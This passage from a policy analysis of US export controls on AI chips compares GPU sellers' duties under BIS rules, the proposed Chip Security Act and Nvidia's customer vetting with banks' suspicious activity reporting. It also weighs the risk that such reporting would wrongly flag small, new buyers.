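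| The customer received some before then, but far more afterward | It may be passing on the extra GPUs | A maker or large distributor |
| The customer gives only a home address and orders too many GPUs for personal use | The customer may be a straw buyer | Any seller |
| The company has little or no presence online, or its English website differs from its other versions in worrying ways | It may be a front company | Any seller |
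| The installation address is unknown, or the seller can't tell whether the customer or its parent has its headquarters in China or another restricted country | The customer may be hiding the user or owner | Any seller can ask, but few can check the answer |
| The GPUs are going to a business that wouldn't normally need many, such as a freight company or mail center | Someone else may be waiting for them | Any seller |
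| The customer's address matches or resembles that of someone on a US restricted list | It may be buying for them | Any seller that checks the lists |
| The stated user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company | The user may not really be there | Any seller that looks up the address |
| The buyer's address is in a country that requires an export license | The sale may be illegal without one | Any seller |
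| The data center can't confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space | The GPUs may be going somewhere else | A maker or large distributor that can judge the answer |
| A cloud provider can't confirm that none of its users has headquarters in China | Chinese companies may be renting the GPUs | A maker or large distributor that can check the provider's customers |

Most of the signs a shop could notice concern addresses and websites, and a front company can rent an office and build a convincing website for far less than a $300,000 server costs. Electricity is harder to fake. OBON, the Thai company in the Supermicro case, allegedly needed false leases and thousands of dummy servers to look as if it had enough data-center space.

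BIS recommends that suppliers visit the data center or use independent auditors. It also advises extra scrutiny of data centers able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. The extra scrutiny would probably not apply to the company in the worked example. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 4,300 of them need about 3 megawatts, or perhaps 6 with the rest of the servers and the cooling.

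The first two signs would also fit many innocent customers. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the controls began, and many companies that now buy GPUs either did not exist then or had no use for them. BIS suggests checking whether a new customer was incorporated after October 2022. This check could help alongside other evidence, but on its own it would flag nearly every AI startup.

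The 11 signs, which add to an older and more general list, do not include payment by a third party or a series of small orders. But in the Hao Global case the deposit came from another company, and repeated small orders would be the most obvious sign that a buyer was trying to stay below a reporting threshold. BIS was looking for GPUs that might leave for China, so a guide to detecting hidden accumulation would have to add signs like these. Even then, a company that bought through well-prepared American front companies might show none of them.

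### Refusing an order without reporting it

A seller with a serious suspicion about an order must not simply ship the GPUs, but it can ask the customer for more information, apply for a license or refuse the order. BIS prohibits companies from going ahead when they have "knowledge" that someone has broken the export rules or is about to, and the rules define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability. Companies also may not "self-blind" by choosing not to ask questions in order to avoid this duty.

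BIS encourages sellers to collect information including the user's name, the installation address, the location of the parent company's headquarters and a signed promise to follow the export rules. A customer's refusal to provide this information may be a warning sign. But the guidance includes no instruction to inform BIS about customers a seller has turned away.

The biggest difference from a SAR is that sellers can turn away a suspicious buyer without telling BIS. Suppose a smuggler approaches ten resellers, nine refuse and the tenth ships the servers. The nine may have done exactly what BIS wants, but BIS has learned nothing from them. If they had been banks dealing with a suspected launderer, FinCEN could have received nine reports, because the duty to file a SAR also covers attempted transactions.

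BIS added to sellers' duties three times in 2026. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible to sell the H200 and less powerful chips to China with a license. The exporter must certify, among other things, that the recipient will check its own customers and that shipments of the product to China and Macau won't exceed half of the shipments for use in the United States. The exporter must also list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. BIS says it will routinely check relevant parts of these certifications.

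BIS learns more about a buyer from such an application than FinCEN learns from most SARs. But only an exporter who admits that the chips are going to China will file one, and a smuggler's supplier won't admit this and may not know it.

In May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad need a license and pointed companies to the procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations. A company that uses this procedure reports its own conduct, whereas a bank that files a SAR reports a customer's.

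The third change was much larger. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, so the details may change.

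Companies with a US headquarters or a US parent don't need this license as long as someone reports the sales every month. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), each report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, any additional users, the final destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The report is due by the first business day of the following month.

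Lawyers disagree about who has to file the report. Morrison Foerster says the exporter, or whoever else transfers the chips, must file it, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the American company receiving them must. National Law Review mentions no minimum quantity. If Morrison Foerster is right, chip sellers now have a reporting duty that doesn't depend on suspicion, and the reports would be a small version of the register, limited to one group of buyers in five countries.

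Smugglers might want to use the exemption. Hao Global, Janford Realtor and Earthmade Computer were all American companies, and a front company like them might claim it for a supposed data center in Malaysia. But its name would then appear in the monthly reports, so BIS could ask to see the data center.

The November rule also makes sellers look beyond their own customers. They need a license if they know that a data center anywhere in the world will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power, equal to about 760 H100s. Data centers linked to share work count together, so a cloud company can't stay below the limit by splitting the GPUs between them. Sellers must also keep records of how the data center checks its customers. If the data center won't disclose this, the seller has to resolve the problem before shipping, and Katten warns that the government will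 presume the seller knew of a prohibited use.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a commentary by export lawyers, objects that BIS treats the ban on renting restricted chips to Chinese companies as if it had existed since 2023. Many companies had thought these rentals were legal. If BIS applies its view to old contracts, a seller would have a good reason not to report a suspicious cloud customer, because the report might reveal that the seller's own earlier sales were illegal.

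### Would the Chip Security Act require reports?

The Chip Security Act would create something closer to a SAR. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill would make chip manufacturers share credible information about the possible diversion of their products to restricted users. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules for reporting unapproved movements of chips or changes of user.

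The duty seems narrower than a bank's. It would fall on manufacturers, so a small reseller who noticed something odd might not have to report it. It also seems to concern chips that have gone somewhere they shouldn't, so it might not cover the smuggler whom nine resellers turned away.

The bill would also require exported chips to have a security mechanism, which could be location signals from the chip, company statements or site inspections, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him that they could do it. He acknowledged that they had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did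 not respond to requests for comment.

A mechanism like this could produce evidence for a report, since a manufacturer that doesn't know where a chip is can hardly report that it has moved. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises the March text for describing the inspections only as "periodic." Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that inspections should be random or come with very little notice, because otherwise people can move evidence before the inspectors arrive. The Supermicro case supports this, since the defendants allegedly had time to set up dummy servers before an audit.

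Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026 but was close to doing so. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland cites people who said the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense package. Congress has passed that package every year for half a century. But the bill would require security mechanisms only on chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it would not help anyone find a hidden cluster in the United States.

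### Nvidia drops half its Asian customers

Nvidia's own checks show that a chip maker can find out much more than a shop can. In July 2026, the *Financial Times* reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Nvidia had created a "white list" of approved buyers after examining its customers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. Nair summarized the report for Reuters in *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports*, but Reuters could not immediately verify it.

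Nvidia's staff visited data centers, verified contracts and interviewed the people who would use the GPUs. More than half of the previous customers failed the first review and came off the list. Many were neoclouds, newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs. They could apply again after making changes. The Commerce Department provided oversight and political backing.

If the report is right, half of Nvidia's Asian customers could not pass a thorough check, and Nvidia found this out only after pressure from Washington. Those customers were not necessarily all smugglers. Some may have been renting GPUs to Chinese companies, which many lawyers thought was legal at the time, and others may only have had poor records. Nobody has published how many failed for each reason.

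A reseller would struggle to copy these checks. Nvidia has most of the market, so a customer who wants its GPUs has to accept interviews and site visits. If one of 30 resellers demanded the same, the customer could buy from another. A reseller also can't afford to fly someone to Malaysia to inspect a data center for an order of two servers.

In November, shortly after BIS issued its new rule, Nvidia reportedly told partners such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia amid scrutiny over China links*, which also relies on the *Financial Times*, says it was unclear how long the halt would last. Stopping every shipment to a country is simpler than judging each customer, but it also cuts off companies that passed the checks.

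At the end of November, Nvidia announced that neocloud customers outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for government audits, according to Eastland. The software would be more useful than a salesperson's impression because it could detect GPUs being moved months after the sale. But it could not reveal who was behind a front company that kept the GPUs where it had promised.

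### The buyer's bank sees all thirty payments

Banks can already report suspicious GPU purchases. In 2023, FinCEN and BIS jointly asked them to look for payments that might involve evasion of US export controls anywhere in the world, whereas earlier joint alerts had focused on Russia. The agencies gave banks a standard phrase to include in the resulting suspicious activity reports (SARs) so that investigators could find them.

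A bank sees payments that a seller may not, such as the one from Fortune Global that funded Hao Global's deposit, or the millions that shipping companies sent to Earthmade Computer. But the bank would usually have to guess what the money was for, because a wire transfer needn't describe the goods.

If the buyer who spreads 750 servers over 30 resellers pays from a single account, its bank sees all 30 payments, totalling $225 million, while each reseller sees only its own sale. The bank can therefore notice the splitting without a register, at least until the buyer opens accounts at other banks or uses front companies.

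Noticing the payments doesn't give the bank a reason to file a SAR. A young AI company that raises money from investors and spends it on computers is behaving as expected. The bank would need to see something odder, such as a real estate company with no property business sending millions to an electronics supplier. So banks are better placed to expose badly disguised smuggling than to flag a company that is lawfully accumulating GPUs.

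Lenders may learn more, because they usually ask what their money will buy. Hindustan Times reports that after Nvidia's halt in November, some bankers stopped issuing about $500 million in credit for a project by Aolani, a Singapore cloud company. Aolani planned to rent computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. A lender with that much at stake has its own reasons to check who will use the GPUs. But a smuggler whose customers pay in advance doesn't need a loan, and so avoids these questions.

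### Why report a good customer?

A reseller that keeps 5 percent of a $7.5 million order for 25 servers would earn $375,000, which could be a large part of a small company's yearly profit. If it suspects that the servers are going to China, it has to investigate and perhaps refuse the order, losing the sale to a less careful competitor.

A bank has an easier choice because it can usually file a SAR and keep the customer, who never finds out. A similar rule for GPUs could let a domestic sale go ahead once the seller had filed a secret report, so a suspicious seller would have to do some paperwork but wouldn't lose the sale. The hidden buyer would get the GPUs, but officials could visit and ask to see them. This wouldn't work for a suspected smuggler, because the GPUs could be in China before anyone read the report.

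Even banks sometimes put a customer's business ahead of reporting. TD Bank served Da Ying Sze for three years even though it had a written policy, a legal duty to report and examiners from several regulators. A GPU reseller has no examiner who regularly reads its files. If it never filed a report, the agency would have trouble telling whether its customers were honest or it wasn't checking them.

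BIS can bring civil or criminal cases against sellers that break the export rules. It can also add foreign companies to its Entity List, which restricts their access to US technology, even if they have broken no rule. Being listed is a powerful threat to a reseller in Singapore whose whole business depends on Nvidia. But these threats work only if BIS finds out what a seller has done, and Grunewald and Fist worry that sellers benefit from knowing little. The ban on self-blinding partly addresses this concern, but it is hard to prove that a company avoided learning something.

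Rewards for informers might do more. In May 2026, the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay informers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that BIS collected because of their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, and employers could not fire or harass the informer. The bill still needed the House's approval at the time.

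The bill is well suited to cases like Supermicro's, in which compliance staff had doubts and senior people allegedly worked to overcome them. It would be less useful in a two-person shop where the owner makes every sale. The bill protects employees from their employers, but it doesn't protect sellers from lawsuits by their customers. Federal law gives banks that protection for SARs, and Congress would probably have to extend it to GPU sellers. Without it, a reseller that wrongly accused a company of smuggling might have to defend itself in court.

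Banks also know their customers much better than GPU sellers do. A bank may have ten years of a restaurant's deposits, so it can see when the pattern changes. A reseller may sell a laboratory four servers and hear nothing until the laboratory needs new ones three years later. Nvidia and the large server makers have longer records and trained compliance staff, so a duty to report suspicious orders could reasonably apply to them before it applies to local computer shops.

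### The laboratory with no website

If Congress punished sellers for missing a suspicious order but not for reporting an innocent one, they would report too many orders. Banks already over-report, and in 2025 regulators had to tell them that a deposit near $10,000 wasn't suspicious in itself. GPU sellers would have even less experience than banks, and because hidden buyers are rare, most of their reports would concern honest customers.

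Sellers would mistakenly flag mainly small and new buyers. Suppose two researchers leave a university in 2026 to start a laboratory. They use a virtual office, have no website yet and want an eight-GPU server delivered to the house where one of them works. They could match four of BIS's 11 signs, although none of the four is evidence of smuggling. Microsoft would match hardly any, because it has a long purchasing history and its data centers are in well-known locations.

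BIS intends its signs as reasons to ask questions rather than proof of wrongdoing. The two researchers could answer most of those questions in an afternoon by showing the seller a lease, an electricity bill and a letter from their investor. A report need not stop the sale. But a nervous seller may find it easier to refuse a $300,000 order than to check the documents, and the laboratory would then have to rent GPUs or find another seller.

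Sellers might also judge people by their names. BIS's warning signs concern where a company has its headquarters and who owns it, not where its employees were born. But a salesperson who has just read about Chinese front companies might overlook this distinction, and a Chinese American researcher's orders could all take longer than a colleague's.

Nvidia let the customers it dropped apply again, so they had a chance to correct a mistake by Nvidia. A secret report modeled on the SAR would not give the laboratory that chance, because the laboratory would never know about it. Regulators could reduce mistakes by requiring each report to include at least one specific fact beyond the buyer's size, age or address, such as a refusal to name the user or payment by an unrelated company. They could also tell sellers which reports had been useful, so that a seller who had reported 50 startups for having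 no website would learn to stop.
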